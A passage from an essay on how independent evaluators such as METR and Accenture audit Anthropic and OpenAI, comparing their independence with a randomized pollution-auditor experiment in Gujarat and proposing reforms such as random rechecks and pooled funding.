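An evaluator who writes "OpenAI declined to attest to a finding about whether staff feel able to object" has nearly published the finding, so companies will probably resist allowing such precise wording.

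The rule also skews published findings towards the favourable. If fourteen of the twenty employees had said they felt free to object, OpenAI would presumably be willing to attest to that. Over many assessments, readers would see most of the favourable interview findings and few of the unfavourable ones, even if every evaluator was honest. Interviewing more people doesn't help, because the selection happens after the interviews.

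OpenAI could fix most of this with a small change, by letting evaluators publish totals from fixed questions put to at least, say, fifteen employees, without names or technical details. A result such as "Fourteen of twenty said they would hesitate to object to a launch" would reveal no trade secrets. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator to count correctly, but they would no longer depend on the company to confirm that its staff are afraid to object.

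### What METR could check at Anthropic

METR published the first results of its work inside Anthropic on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. This matters because a company whose models help to build their successors could lose track of how fast its models are improving. A companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), checks what Anthropic told the public about this acceleration in August. Anthropic gave METR the private version of the Risk Report and a large amount of other unpublished data.

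METR could therefore compare a public safety claim with the material behind it, which almost no one outside an AI company had been able to do. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is supposed to prompt action before the danger is serious, so the disagreement matters even though both sides thought the risk was low.

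Readers can't check most of this for themselves. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Some of the removed items were hard even to describe without revealing them. METR did publish a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

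Much of the redacted evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. This makes the redactions more of a problem, because readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, and other experts can't offer a second opinion.

Anthropic's reason for redaction is believable here because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research is partly a set of instructions. The same reason would be a poor one for removing evidence about culture, since a competitor can't train a better model by knowing that a safety researcher objected in March and got an answer in May. If a company redacted such evidence, readers would have more reason for suspicion than they do here.

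The assessment didn't cover whether Anthropic's staff raise concerns or whether managers listen. But Amodei's pledge included verifying that the company follows its safety practices, and METR's access should make that possible. METR could pick ten recent safety decisions at random and look for the record of each, including any objections. Six people with employee-like access could probably do this in a few weeks.

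### What happened when pollution auditors stopped working for the polluters

Critics of these arrangements argue that an evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill can't be independent of it. A field experiment in India shows how badly such dependence can distort an audit, and how much changing the incentives can help (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

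The state of Gujarat requires factories with a high potential to pollute to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. The factory chose the auditor, paid the auditor and could hire another one next time. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on 473 factories over two years. They left 240 of them under the old system and randomly chose 233 for a new one with these rules:

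- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, set high enough to cover the cost of taking proper measurements.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of factories soon afterwards and took the same readings again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

The engineers also measured emissions at factories under the old system, so the researchers could check how honest the usual audits were. Auditors reported that 7% of those factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, when 59% actually did. A suspiciously large number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

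The old reports were nearly useless. Out of 100 factories, 93 got a clean report, and at least 52 of those 93 were exceeding the limit. A regulator who read a clean report should therefore have put the chance that the factory was breaking the law at 56% or more, compared with 59% before reading it.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more truthfully at the factories where it had been randomly assigned, so the improvement didn't come from selecting auditors who were more honest.

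The factories' emissions also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, a modest average effect. The worst polluters made the largest cuts, which makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, and owners who could no longer buy a clean report had to clean up or risk closure.

Each factory got the whole package of rules, so the experiment can't show how much each rule contributed. The experiment also measured something an engineer can measure again a week later, whereas nobody can go back and measure how frightened employees were in October. But the difference between the two groups was so large that anyone designing an audit would find the result hard to ignore.

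### Are the evaluators independent?

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic. He published his essay in mid-September, after Amodei's pledge and before METR moved in. He cites METR's social ties, size and money, and Anthropic's ability to end the arrangement whenever it likes.

Payment is the easiest feature to compare with Gujarat. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no compensation for risk assessments, and METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. This removes the most obvious fault in the old Gujarat system. However, METR accepts free use of the companies' models, which Gyges points out could be worth millions of dollars.

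Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a programme at RAND, a research organisation, to Coefficient Giving, a funder whose main backers have invested in Anthropic and whose former chief executive now works at Anthropic. He admits he can't prove that anyone intended the money to reach METR. Even if he is right about the route, a donor two steps away has much less influence than a factory owner who pays an auditor directly. But METR's ban on donations from frontier company staff wouldn't cover this funding.

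METR is unpaid, but its next assignment at Anthropic still depends entirely on Anthropic. The new auditors in Gujarat could report a violation and still have work the following month, because their next assignment didn't depend on the factory. This independence may have been the important change in Gujarat, and no arrangement at Anthropic or OpenAI reproduces it.

METR's record is the best evidence against this objection. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed another of Anthropic's risk reports and said publicly that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the analysis and found that a survey Anthropic had cited, on how staff used the company's models, was too small and too crudely worded to reveal much about risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR far more access than before, and METR again disagreed publicly, this time over the warning threshold.

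A completely captured evaluator would hardly have published either review. But Anthropic could accept both criticisms without much harm. METR agreed that the July models posed little risk, and neither review stopped a product launch. The record shows that METR will publish moderately bad news and that Anthropic will tolerate it, but not what either would do if METR concluded that Anthropic had to stop using its best model the week before a release.

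Gyges worries most about social ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accounting rules would disqualify an auditor with such close personal connections. METR addresses this with a conflict-of-interest policy, under which it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports.

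Disclosure is useful, but a reader who learns that an evaluator has friends at Anthropic doesn't know how much to discount the findings. METR has six people on the team, so it could exclude anyone with a close friend or former partner at Anthropic. That might be difficult, because the field is small and people often move between evaluators and developers. Mikita Balesni, for example, helped found Apollo, joined OpenAI and later lost his job there. OpenAI's rules for its assessors include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which would at least slow such moves.

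Gyges was also right that METR is tiny compared with Anthropic, which employs thousands of people, and he questioned whether it had enough relevant staff. METR has fewer than 30 technical staff, but it has since assigned six to Anthropic and agreed to work at OpenAI as well. Six people can't watch a whole company, but they don't need to if they can choose their own random samples.

His comparison with government regulators is less convincing, because he measures METR against regulators at their best. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had legal powers, government salaries and no need to please the bank, but the bank collapsed anyway. Independence makes an honest finding more likely, but somebody still has to act on it.

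Anthropic's choice of Accenture, a consulting company, as another evaluator is harder to defend because the two are business partners. In December 2025 they announced a joint business group and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Claude so that they could help clients adopt it. Anthropic wrote in October that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has revenue of about $70 billion a year and would survive without Anthropic. But the people who run the joint business would not welcome a report that Anthropic had been careless, and clients who read it might cancel projects.

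Accenture may have skills that the nonprofits lack, since large consulting firms routinely examine how companies make decisions. It could reduce its conflict of interest by using staff whose pay and promotion don't depend on the joint business, and by letting someone else check their work. Without these safeguards, a favourable report from Accenture would be weak evidence, because a business partner would have strong reasons to describe any problems gently.

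Anthropic and OpenAI could copy parts of the Gujarat system without waiting for a law. Evaluators are too few and too specialised to be assigned purely at random, but the companies could let an outside body choose from a list of qualified ones, and pay into a common fund that they don't control. They could also promise to end an evaluator's access during a fixed term only for a security breach, and to let the evaluator publish the reason if they ended it early.

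Rechecking an evaluator's findings might be the easiest option to arrange. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A second organisation could take a random tenth of METR's findings at Anthropic, look at the same unredacted evidence and publish how often it agreed with METR. Readers still wouldn't see the evidence, but they would learn whether two evaluators who couldn't consult each other had read it the same way. METR would also know in advance that somebody might check its work.
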